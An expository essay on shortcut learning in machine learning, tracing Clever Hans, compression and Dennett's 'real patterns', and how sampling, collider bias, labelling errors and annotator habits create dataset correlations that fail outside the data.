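# Shortcuts and annotation artifacts: patterns that are real in a dataset but not in the world

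## Samples, compression and shortcuts

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic. Machine learning researchers use his name for models that reach right answers by relying on an unintended cue. Such a cue holds in the training data but can fail in the situations the model was built for.

Hans's owner, a Mr von Osten, taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, and rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots. By 1904 he was showing the horse daily, for free, in a courtyard in the north of the city. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, and he spelled out words by tapping the row and column of each letter on the chart. He also answered strangers when his owner was away, which made fraud hard to believe. Thirteen men, including a circus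 manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, investigated in September 1904 and ruled out tricks.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), described the experiments that settled the matter. He varied two things that normally went together with a correct answer. One was whether the questioner knew the answer. When Pfungst held up numeral cards so that nobody present could see the numerals except Hans, the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 when the questioner knew the numeral. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the totals. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so the horse's tiredness or mood could not explain the difference.

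The other thing was whether Hans could see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he still got a view of the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly did not. (In 11 more nobody could tell.)

Hans was responding to small movements by the questioner. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward a little, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but held still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Von Osten did not know he was signalling. Pfungst called the horse's habit "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education".

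When the questioner knew the answer, counting and watching the questioner's head would both have earned Hans the same carrots, so more trials of this kind could add correct answers but not show which method he used. Even trials meant to distinguish the two could still expose him to someone who knew the answer. In one series of calendar questions, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, and it was later found that his keeper, who was standing nearby, had known those four.

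### Datasets and held-out tests

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as an X-ray, with a label, the answer somebody has given for it, such as "pneumonia". A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit the labels in one part of the dataset, the training set. Developers hold out the rest as a test set and score the model on it, because a model can fit the training labels by memorising them, which doesn't help with new cases.

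A dataset's target domain is the part of the world that the dataset is meant to represent and in which its user wants predictions to hold, such as every chest X-ray that a children's hospital will take next year. The collecting process is everything that turned the target domain into a dataset, including which patients came in, which machine took the pictures, who labelled them and how a technician saved the files. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) makes much the same distinction, using P_gt for the ground-truth distribution, which nobody can sample directly, and P for the distorted version of it from which the dataset comes.

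Researchers usually make a test set by shuffling the dataset and holding out a fixed fraction. Both parts are then samples from P, so the test score is a good estimate of how often the model is right under P, which can differ from how often it is right in the target domain. Suppose that every X-ray of a sick child in the dataset happens to be a larger file. After the shuffle, this is true of both the training set and the test set, so a model that relies on file size scores as well as one that relies on the lungs. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would give a more precise estimate of accuracy under P, but still not an estimate of accuracy in the target domain.

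In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a public collection of children's chest X-rays without using the images themselves. Its inputs were each file's size, pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, bytes per pixel, colour mode and compression settings. In five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training pool into five parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other four, its balanced accuracy was 0.992. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on sick and healthy children, so guessing scores 0.5.) On the collection's separate test set, the score fell to 0.496.

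The same researchers trained a classifier to guess which part of the collection an image came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored only 0.542 when comparing two parts that they had split off from the training pool themselves, and 0.697 when comparing the pool with the official test set. For X-rays of healthy children, the second score was 0.898. The cause of the difference between the pool and the test set is unknown because the published records do not cover how the hospital and the curators handled the images. But that difference revealed the file cue, and some earlier studies had combined the two sets and shuffled them, which spreads the cue over both sides of the split.

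Harder splits help up to a point. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for making them, reports that a classifier scored 98% on a random split of a toy dataset and between 59% and 91% on five splits chosen to make the test set unlike the training set. But a split can only rearrange what the dataset contains. If every large file in the dataset belongs to a sick child, that will be true in both the training set and the test set, however the data is split.

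### Prediction as compression

Most classifiers and language models output probabilities, and training usually scores them by log loss. If the model gave probability p to the outcome that occurred, the loss is −log₂ p. This is also the number of bits an ideal code uses for an outcome of probability p. The length is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, about 0.0145 bits for 0.99, and about 6.6 bits for 0.01.

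Arithmetic coding encodes a whole string at once, which lets the fractions of a bit for each symbol add up. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45. It divides that stretch in proportion to the model's probabilities for the next letter and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36. It repeats this step for each remaining letter. The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities. Identifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the length of the message equals the total log loss to within a couple of bits. A receiver with the same model can reverse the process and recover the string exactly.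 Lower log loss therefore means a shorter encoding, so training a language model in the standard way is training a compressor. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) draws the same equivalence for the next-token objective of language models.

Because prediction and compression are equivalent, a language model can be used as a compressor. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. The 43.4% figure leaves out the model, which the receiver also needs. The full description length is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data with the model's help. By this measure, a gigabyte of Wikipedia compressed with the seven-billion-parameter model Llama 2 takes up about fourteen gigabytes.

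One might conclude that large networks do not really compress anything. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that they can, given a better way of sending the model. Their sender has to transmit the labels y of a dataset to a receiver who already holds the inputs x, at a cost of

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, which is exactly the usual classification loss. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a code that treats all ten digits as equally likely needs 60,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 199,000. They then sent the labels in blocks. Before each block, sender and receiver train the same network on the labels already sent, so the parameters never have to travel. The total came to 4,100 bits, and the network was right on 99.5% of the test images. Random labels do not compress at all, even though a network can memorise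 them perfectly.

Compression thus separates regularities from memorised noise, but it does not separate regularities in the lungs from regularities in file size. In an invented dataset of 5,000 X-rays with two equally common labels, listing the labels one by one takes 5,000 bits. A rule that predicts the label from file size, is right 99% of the time and gives its answer a probability of 0.99 cuts this to about 400 bits, plus the few needed to state the rule. The pattern is real by the criterion of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a regularity as real if it allows a shorter description than the item-by-item listing. At a hospital where file size is unrelated to illness, the same rule is right half the time, and each label takes 3.3 bits on average, more than three times the one bit needed without a model.

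### Spurious correlations, annotation artifacts and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a correlation in the data that the user does not want a model to rely on, usually because it fails elsewhere. Statisticians use the phrase more strictly, for a correlation that arises by coincidence or from a common cause, without either variable affecting the other. Machine learning researchers have mostly dropped that meaning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that appealed to causation. Far more common objections were that a correlation does not generalise (44%) or is irrelevant to the task (36%). Other objections were that it does harm (28%) or that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could give several reasons.

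The looser usage has some merit. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet, as Bell and Wang point out, a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. But the looser usage makes spuriousness depend on what somebody wants, which nobody can determine by inspecting the data alone. This makes it hard to define spuriousness statistically. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) requires the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, and Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect in the data. The objection seems right, because the file-size cue would be just as unwanted if it never failed in the training pool.

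Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations by their origin. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so the correlation between a water background and the label "waterbird" is world-induced. If only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, the correlation between signature and label comes from how the data was collected, and is called sampling-induced.

An annotation artifact is a regularity that comes from the habits of the people or models who wrote or labelled the data. The term in this sense goes back to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which studied datasets for which paid online workers read a sentence and wrote, among other things, a new sentence that contradicts it. A quick way to do this is to add "not". For a picture caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker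 wrote that a woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. This contradiction is valid, and someone who proofread such a dataset line by line would find nothing to correct. As Gururangan and colleagues stress, artifacts skew the sample towards certain kinds of example without making any single example incorrect.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data collected like the training data and fails when the conditions change. Correlations and artifacts are in the dataset, whereas a shortcut is something a model does with them, so evidence that a dataset contains a correlation is not enough to show that a model uses it. The file-only classifier proves that the X-ray collection contains a spurious correlation, but Vangala and colleagues note that it does not prove that any particular neural network trained on the pictures uses that correlation. For Hans, there was evidence of both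 the correlation and its use. The head movement came at the right count, and the blinders showed that he relied on what he saw.

### Four kinds of decision rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules by the data on which they succeed. Their toy task is to tell pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller.

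| Kind of rule | Training set | New data, collected the same way | Data collected differently | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" if any pixel is white |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails | Look the picture up among the training pictures |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | Go by position, or count the white pixels |
| Intended | works | works | works | Go by shape |

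A held-out test set made by shuffling and splitting a dataset has the same patterns as the training set. It catches overfitting, as it was designed to, but it gives the shortcut and the intended rule the same score. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It did well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places, so it had learned position. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters all over an image, so which shortcuts a model can learn depends on its architecture as well as the data.

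The fourth column is harder to fill in than it looks. Testing on pictures with stars and moons of random size exposes a rule that counts white pixels, but it doesn't expose a rule based on position unless the positions change too. Each altered test exposes only the rules that depend on what it altered, which is why Pfungst needed blinders as well as questioners who did not know the answer.

A rule is a shortcut only relative to a target domain, so testing for shortcuts requires choosing which different data to test on. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Bell and Wang complain that researchers seldom specify the distributions to which a model should generalise. The target cannot include every possible distribution, because any correlation breaks down in some of them and every rule would then be a shortcut. If all the stars that a user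 will ever need to classify are at the top right or bottom left, and all the moons are in the other two corners, then position is a good way to tell them apart.

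## Real patterns in a biased sample

The file-size rule for X-rays passes Dennett's test for a real pattern, although no hospital would want to use it. Dennett (1991) devised the test in *Real Patterns* to address whether beliefs exist, not to assess datasets, so this may not be a defect in the test. He argued that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are real. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict from what he sees and wants that he will duck, but predicting this from photons and nerve cells would be hopeless. To explain what makes any pattern real, Dennett started with six small pictures made of dots, which are much simpler than a person.

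### Six frames of dots

Each picture, or frame, has ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, Dennett's program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so the rows together form five black bars. He named this pattern "bar code". The program also added random noise. Frame D is nearly clean, frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F has so much noise that nobody can see any bars.

Suppose someone must send a frame to a receiver who has to reproduce it exactly. The sender could give the colour of every dot in order, which Dennett calls the bit map and which takes 900 bits for 900 dots. Frame D also has a shorter description: ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. How much shorter depends on the noise. If the program flipped 1% of the dots, an ideal code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions. At 25% it needs about 730, and at 50% it needs all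 900, so mentioning the bars only makes the message longer. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar series of images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, in which six checkerboards of 65 KB each compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB as the noise increases.

On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real in some data if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. A person looking at frame B rewritten in hexadecimal digits would probably see no pattern, but the pattern would still be there. A cue in the size of image files is also a real pattern, even though a radiologist looking at the pictures would never notice it.

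Dennett made frame F with the same program as the others, changing only the noise ratio. He still declines to say it contains a hidden bar code, because no description that uses the bars is shorter than the bit map. So his test applies to the data, not to the mechanism that produced them.

### Why a shortcut is a real pattern

Applied to a shortcut, the criterion gives a short argument:

1. A pattern is real in some data if it allows a shorter description of those data than the bit map.
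2. The regularity that a shortcut relies on allows a shorter description of the labels in its dataset.
3. So that regularity is a real pattern in that dataset.

The first premise is Dennett's. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) contains a similar premise, that any predictor more accurate than assuming complete independence captures a pattern in the data. The second premise follows from the equivalence of prediction and compression, as long as the dataset is large enough that using the rule saves more bits than stating it requires.

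Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, accepts that shortcuts compress data, but he would not call the result a real pattern. He holds that compression is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and adds in a note that a system relying on image texture or background "compresses noise rather than signal". This description seems wrong. In the two-part accounting that Freeborn himself uses, noise is the information the sender must still supply after sending the model. A texture cue that predicts the labels is part of the model. It is also not an accident of one sample, since a second dataset collected in the same way would contain it again. Freeborn has a better reason to deny that shortcuts are real patterns, because he also requires a regularity to stay stable in the target system when conditions change in relevant ways. The file-size cue compresses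 well but fails that requirement.

So the argument succeeds, but its conclusion is only about the dataset. Gładziejewski (2025) writes in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that patterns are patterns "in something", and one of his examples is the text on which a language model trains. To get from the X-ray files to sick children, we need the further premise that whatever shortens the description of the sample would also shorten the description of the target domain. That premise is about how the sample was collected, and nothing in the criterion supports it. In an interview, the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse says that information theory supplies criteria for patterns in data and that Dennett adapts them to patterns in the world, which is the step where a biased sample causes problems.

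### Betting on the next datum

Dennett does discuss data not yet collected. He describes a frame as "a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data", and a few pages later he imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next datum in a series.

Jones sees bar code with a lot of noise, and allows for frequent errors when he looks for odds to bet at. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he expects only 5% errors, though his predictions take more work. Both do better than chance and get rich, and Dennett counts both patterns as real. Which one to use depends on how much complexity one will accept for more accuracy. When Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, Jones points to his winnings: "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke." Astrology fails this test because, as Dennett remarks, people have got rich by selling its patterns to others, but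 nobody has got rich by betting on them.

In the betting passage, a pattern must therefore continue to hold as well as give a short description of the data in hand. James Ladyman and Don Ross later included this requirement in their definition of a real pattern, while McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, denies that prediction or compression can identify the patterns that belong to the world. Dennett does not require a pattern to hold everywhere, since he accepts generalisations that hold only "provided nothing encroaches".

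But the next frame comes from the same program as the earlier ones, and the frames are not pictures of anything else. The example therefore cannot show what happens when the process that made the data differs from the world beyond the window.

The example is easy to change so that they do. Suppose the frames are photocopies of printed originals, and a scratch on the copier's glass turns column 15 black. In bar code that column is white, so each copy of a clean original has ten extra black dots. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing all ten as exceptions takes about 98. Naming the column takes about 7 bits, plus a few to say that it is a column. By Dennett's criterion, the line is a real pattern in the copies. Jones can win by betting on the line in the next copy, but if he bets on it in the originals, he will lose on all ten dots.

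Dennett discusses a related case. He made more frames by scattering dots around five centres, then running a simple contrast enhancer that repeatedly took a slit three dots high and changed all its dots to the majority colour. This turned blurred bands into bars with what he calls "artifact" edges. He thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference in origin and describe these frames as bar code too. With the photocopies, ignoring origin would be reasonable for someone who has to predict copies, but not for someone who needs to know about the originals.

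### Sample, collecting process and target domain

A regularity can hold in the finite sample, in the collection process or in the target domain. A regularity in the sample only has to be true of the items collected. If it holds in the collection process, it will appear again whenever the same people collect more data in the same way. If it holds in the target domain, it is true of the cases the user cares about, regardless of how they are collected.

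A regularity of the target domain may be missing from a sample, as when a sign of illness appears only in teenagers and the sample contains only infants. New data from the same source can show that a regularity was an accident of the sample. But to tell whether a regularity belongs to the collecting process or to the target domain, one needs data collected differently or independent knowledge of how the original data were collected.

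In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) applied Dennett's criterion to a trained network and arrived at a similar division. They trained the network to detect breast cancer metastases in small patches of lymph node tissue, using patches from one Dutch hospital, the Radboud University Medical Center, and labels from pathologists' annotations. They then tested it on two held-out Radboud slides and on all 34,904 patches from a second hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina, which prepares and stains its slides differently. Over five training runs, the AUC (the probability that the network ranks a random metastatic patch above a random healthy one) averaged 0.98 at Radboud and 0.94 at Canisius Wilhelmina.

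Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the network learned two kinds of real pattern. Some come from how Radboud prepares its slides, and others distinguish metastatic tissue from healthy tissue and are shared across the hospitals. Philosophers of science contrast prediction with accommodation, which is success on evidence that a theory was built to fit. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct answer on a Radboud patch counts as accommodation even if the patch was held out of training, because it contains the same patterns that the network was trained to fit. By this standard, Jones's winnings are less impressive than he thinks, because he bets only on output from the program whose pattern he has already learned.

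The two scores do not show which patterns the network used, and the gap of 0.04 (give or take 0.02) could partly reflect harder slides at the second hospital. More importantly, a pattern can appear in both hospitals' data and still come from how people collected the data. For example, exactly half of the patches from each hospital are metastatic because people chose them that way, not because of anything in lymph nodes. This even split saves no bits and doesn't affect the AUC, but a cue that entered both hospitals' patches in the same way could save bits and raise both scores. Agreement between two collections is evidence about the target domain, but its strength depends on how differently people made the collections.

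### Chance and bias, counted in bits

Patterns that appear in a sample by chance are the easier problem, because compression mostly removes them. Suppose we label ten images by flipping a coin for each, and each image also has 1,024 random yes-or-no features. Any one feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so on average one will. If the receiver already has the features, the sender can transmit the labels by naming the matching feature. But naming one of 1,024 features takes 10 bits, the same as sending the ten labels directly, so the match doesn't compress the labels.

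Giving the lucky feature a short name after seeing the labels would be cheating. Dennett discusses the same trick in a footnote. The single letter "F" doesn't count as a very short description of frame F, because the description has to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame needs names as long as the bit map.

Now take 1,000 images, half with the label "sick" and half with the label "healthy", and a rule that takes 20 bits to state and is right on 90% of them. A code based on the rule gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Each correct answer then costs −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and each error costs −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. The total is

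20 + (900 × 0.152) + (100 × 3.32) ≈ 489 bits,

compared with 1,000 for listing the labels.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for a saving that large. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 binary labels, but fewer than 2⁴⁹⁰ messages of 489 bits or less. If coin flips had produced the labels, a code fixed in advance would have a chance below 1 in 2⁵¹⁰ of compressing them to 489 bits or less. Searching through many rules does not make luck a more plausible explanation. There are about a million 20-bit rules, and if they all guessed at random, the most accurate would be right on roughly 58% of the labels. Using that rule would save slightly less than the 20 bits needed to specify it.

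So something made the cue and the label go together. It could be the illness, or a technician who saved the files of sick children at a higher quality. The calculation gives 489 bits in either case.

The difference appears when the same code meets images for which the cue is unrelated to the label. The rule is then right on about 500 of 1,000 and wrong on 500, and the labels cost

(500 × 0.152) + (500 × 3.32) ≈ 1,737 bits,

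plus the 20 for the rule. The bit map would have been much cheaper.

The same calculation applies to betting. Suppose Jones bets on each label at even odds, putting 90% of his money on the rule's answer and 10% on the other. He multiplies his money by 1.8 when the rule is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong. Over the first 1,000 labels, his money doubles 531 times, which is the number of bits the code saves before subtracting the bits needed to state the rule. Over 1,000 labels unrelated to the cue, it halves 737 times. Betting and compressing are the same test when they use the same data. The betting passage adds something only because Jones has to bet on data he hasn't seen, and whether he gets rich depends on where those data come from.

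### Millhouse's objections

Millhouse has other reasons for denying that compressibility is enough. In "Really Real Patterns" (2021), he notes that data often need interpreting before anyone can find a pattern in them. A Santa Fe Institute article about the paper gives the example of researchers who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking, to warn neuroscientists against over-reading their data. Millhouse proposes that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. If a system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to carry out the interpretation.

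The salmon is a weak argument against compressibility. A brain scan covers thousands of points, and some of them will match almost anything by chance, like the features that matched the coin flips. A code that had to list the matching points would probably save no space. Frame F is a better argument, because anyone free to decide for each dot whether "black" means black or white can read a perfect bar code into it. But the list of those decisions is about as long as the bit map, so Millhouse's criterion rules this reading out.

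Ease of interpretation is much less useful for ruling out shortcuts. A program can use file size by reading one number and comparing it with a threshold, while recognising pneumonia from the shadows in a lung takes a far longer program. If ease of interpretation were the measure, the file-size cue would count as more real than the shadows.

Dennett regards a simple high-level model, such as a description of somebody's beliefs, as a compressed version of the detailed behaviour it describes. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse objects to this link between models and compression. He argues that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's view and undermines the usual justification for calling the patterns these models describe real.

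Classifiers are one case that fits his account only loosely, though he doesn't use them as an example. The sender of a frame has to reproduce every dot, whereas the sender in Blier and Ollivier's scheme transmits only labels. The file-size rule can therefore save thousands of bits by compressing the labels somebody assigned to the images, without shortening the description of the lungs in them.

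## How selecting a sample creates correlations

A scratch on a copier's glass changes every copy. Selection can create a pattern without changing a single case, because it affects which cases the learner sees. Statisticians describe it with a variable S, which is 1 for a case that enters the dataset and 0 for a case that does not. If x is the input and y the label, the population has the distribution P(x, y), but the learner sees only P(x, y | S = 1). The two are related by

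P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1).

The factor P(S = 1 | x, y) is the probability that a case with input x and label y enters the sample. If it is the same for every case, the sample differs from the population only by chance. If it varies, some combinations of input and label are more common in the sample than in the population. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a study that tests whether a training programme raises earnings. People who earn more are more likely to report their earnings, so the estimate is biased however many people take part.

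### Colliders and Berkson's paradox

Suppose that half of a population has trait A, half has trait B, and the two are independent. Then a quarter of people have both traits, a quarter have only A, a quarter have only B, and a quarter have neither. A clinic records only people with at least one of the traits, so its records omit the last group and contain the other three in equal numbers.

| | Population | Records |
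|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(A given B) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(A given not B) | 1/2 | 1 |

Sending the value of A for each record takes 0.918 bits on average if the receiver knows only that two thirds of the records have A. If the receiver also knows B, each record with B needs 1 bit and the rest need none, for an average of 0.667 bits, because two thirds of the records have B. Knowing B therefore saves about 0.25 bits per record, though it saves nothing in the population. By Dennett's criterion, the dependence is a real pattern in the records, even though every record is accurate and neither trait affects the other. A code that relies on it fails outside the clinic because it has no message for a person with neither trait.

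Being recorded is a collider here, meaning a variable that two others influence. Looking only at some values of a collider can make its two causes correlated. Berkson (1946) described this effect among hospital patients in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, and it is now called Berkson's paradox. A patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, such as gallbladder disease. Gallbladder disease can therefore be more common in patients without diabetes than in patients with it, even if the two diseases are unrelated in the general population.

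For thirty years this was mostly a theoretical worry. Then *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, by Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues, tested for it using household surveys, which asked random samples of people about their illnesses and recent hospital stays. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, gives some of the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of one condition among people with and without another and equal 1 if the two are unrelated. Among 2,784 people, the odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement was 1.06. Among the 257 of them who had been in hospital in the previous six months, it was 4.06.

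The surveys also show where the difference came from. Of the people with both conditions, 29% had been in hospital, compared with 7% of those with only respiratory disease, 10% of those with only bone disease and 9% of those with neither. Selection multiplies the odds ratio by

(chance of entry with both × chance with neither) / (chance with only one × chance with only the other),

which here is about 3.8. In another pair of conditions, fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the odds ratio fell from 1.89 in the population to 0.37 in hospital. But only one hospital patient had both, so luck could explain that reversal.

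Selection creates no correlation between the two traits when the multiplier is 1. This happens if, for example, one trait doubles the chance of entry, the other triples it and both together multiply it by six. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) also notes this. The multiplier is also 1 if entry depends on only one of the traits. Choosing equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, for example, changes how common sickness is in the dataset but cannot by itself turn an unrelated feature into a cue.

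Griffith and colleagues describe a British app on which people reported symptoms during the pandemic. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a kind of blood pressure drug, were about twice as likely as other users to report an infection. Among users who had been tested, the drugs looked slightly protective if anything. The app's researchers found that uneven participation was enough to explain the original association, since people who worry about their health and people with symptoms may both be more likely to send in data.

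A correlation created by selection can still help predict cases selected in the same way. Griffith and colleagues point out that a model trained on people tested for COVID-19 in London should do well on people tested in the north-east of England, if similar people get tested in both places. It would do worse on the general population.

Collider bias can produce a correlation that doesn't exist in the population, whereas a correlation that has a common cause, like the one between moonlight and tides, exists there too. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives the example of carrying matches, which is correlated with lung cancer because smoking leads to both.

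### Separate sources and uneven errors

Taking each label from a different source can produce an even stronger correlation. Suppose two hospitals each have equal numbers of sick and healthy children, and their machines leave different marks on X-rays. If a collector takes only sick children from one hospital and the same number of healthy children from the other, the mark identifies every label in the dataset. It provides one full bit of information about each image's label, even though it provides no information about which children are sick within either hospital.

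Formally, this is another collider, since whether a case enters the dataset depends on both the hospital and the diagnosis. It deserves separate attention because every difference between the sources becomes a cue at once, including differences nobody has thought of. It is also easier to prevent, by collecting examples of both labels from each source.

Medical researchers have met the same problem when choosing a comparison group for patients. Sackett reports two comparisons, made at the same institution, of women with and without endometrial cancer. About the same share of the cancer patients had taken oestrogen in both (38% and 40%). In the first, the women without endometrial cancer came from a tumour registry, and only 6% had taken oestrogen. In the second, they came from a registry of women who had undergone a surgical examination or hysterectomy, and 28% had taken it. The odds ratio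 between oestrogen and cancer was 9.8 in the first comparison and 1.7 in the second. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, which leads doctors to look for cancer, so the larger figure may be inflated. Sackett leaves open whether restricting the comparison to women who had the same examination overcorrects.

Labeling errors can create a correlation even if every member of the population enters the dataset. Suppose that half of all patients are ill, and that half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones have some harmless feature. Doctors diagnose everyone correctly, except that they label 20% of the healthy patients who have the feature as ill. Then 60% of patients with the feature have the label "ill", compared with 50% of the others. Knowing the feature saves only about 0.007 bits per label, but over 10,000 labels it saves about 73 bits, which is more than enough to state a short rule.

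The error can also be in the input. In one study that Sackett cites, 28% of mothers whose pregnancies had ended in foetal death or malformation reported taking drugs that the researchers could not confirm from earlier interviews or health records, compared with 20% of mothers with normal pregnancies. Because the errors depended on the outcome, they could create a correlation between drugs and outcome, whereas errors equally common in both groups would tend to weaken one.

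Sackett considers such errors easier to prevent than biased sampling. For example, researchers can ask about past exposures before anyone knows the diagnosis, or keep the diagnosis from the interviewer. But a method that corrects only for selection will not remove these errors, because they do not depend on who entered the dataset.

### Writers who reject examples

Many language datasets consist of sentences that people wrote specifically for them. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) treat the writers' habits as a form of selection. They start from an ideal distribution in which no single word is correlated with the label, so half of the examples containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. In their model, a writer draws an example from this distribution. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again.

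Out of every 100 examples drawn with the word, the writer keeps all 50 positive ones and 50(1 − r) negative ones. The share of positive examples among those kept is therefore

P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 1/2 if the writer never rejects anything, 2/3 if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 1. In the clinic's records, r is 1 because the clinic rejects everyone who has neither trait, so everyone without B has A. Gardner and colleagues claim only that this process approximates the outcome of writers' habits, not that writers actually work this way.

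To find words that depart from the ideal, they use a standard test for proportions. If a word occurs n times and a fraction p of those occurrences have a given label, then

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the fraction expected without bias. They applied it to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so p₀ is 1/3. With 28,000 different words, some would look biased by luck, so they divided their significance level of 1% by 28,000. That puts the threshold at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then has to go with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artifact, while for a word that occurs 10,000 times 36% is enough.

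Dividing by 28,000 has much the same effect as subtracting the bits needed to describe a pattern from the bits it saves. A word exactly at the threshold saves about 18 bits in encoding the labels of the examples it appears in, and naming one word out of 28,000 takes about 15 bits.

Many words in SNLI passed the threshold. Some, such as "nobody", nearly always appear with one label, but others, including "for", "to" and "there", are common words that lean only slightly toward one. To test whether models learn these correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability when the word had a high z, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". In a similar dataset about a hundredth of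 the size, the difference for "follows" was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues admit, so the result is weak evidence about how much the model relies on these words in whole sentences.

They also write that larger datasets deviate more from the ideal, but it would be more accurate to say that the deviations become easier to detect, since 1/(2 − r) does not depend on n. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because the biases then tend to cancel, but it doesn't remove habits that all the writers share, such as those that come from the instructions. Editing finished examples can also help if the edits change the label about half the time, regardless of which words are edited. In edited yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, the median rate of label changes was 43%, and almost no word still had a detectable correlation with the answer. Editors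 of film reviews changed the label every time, and the edited reviews deviated from the ideal about as much as the originals.

### Are all single-word correlations spurious?

Gardner and colleagues go further and claim that in language understanding, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. They argue that context can reverse the meaning of any word. A reviewer can call a film "not amazing", or call it "amazing" sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by one word.

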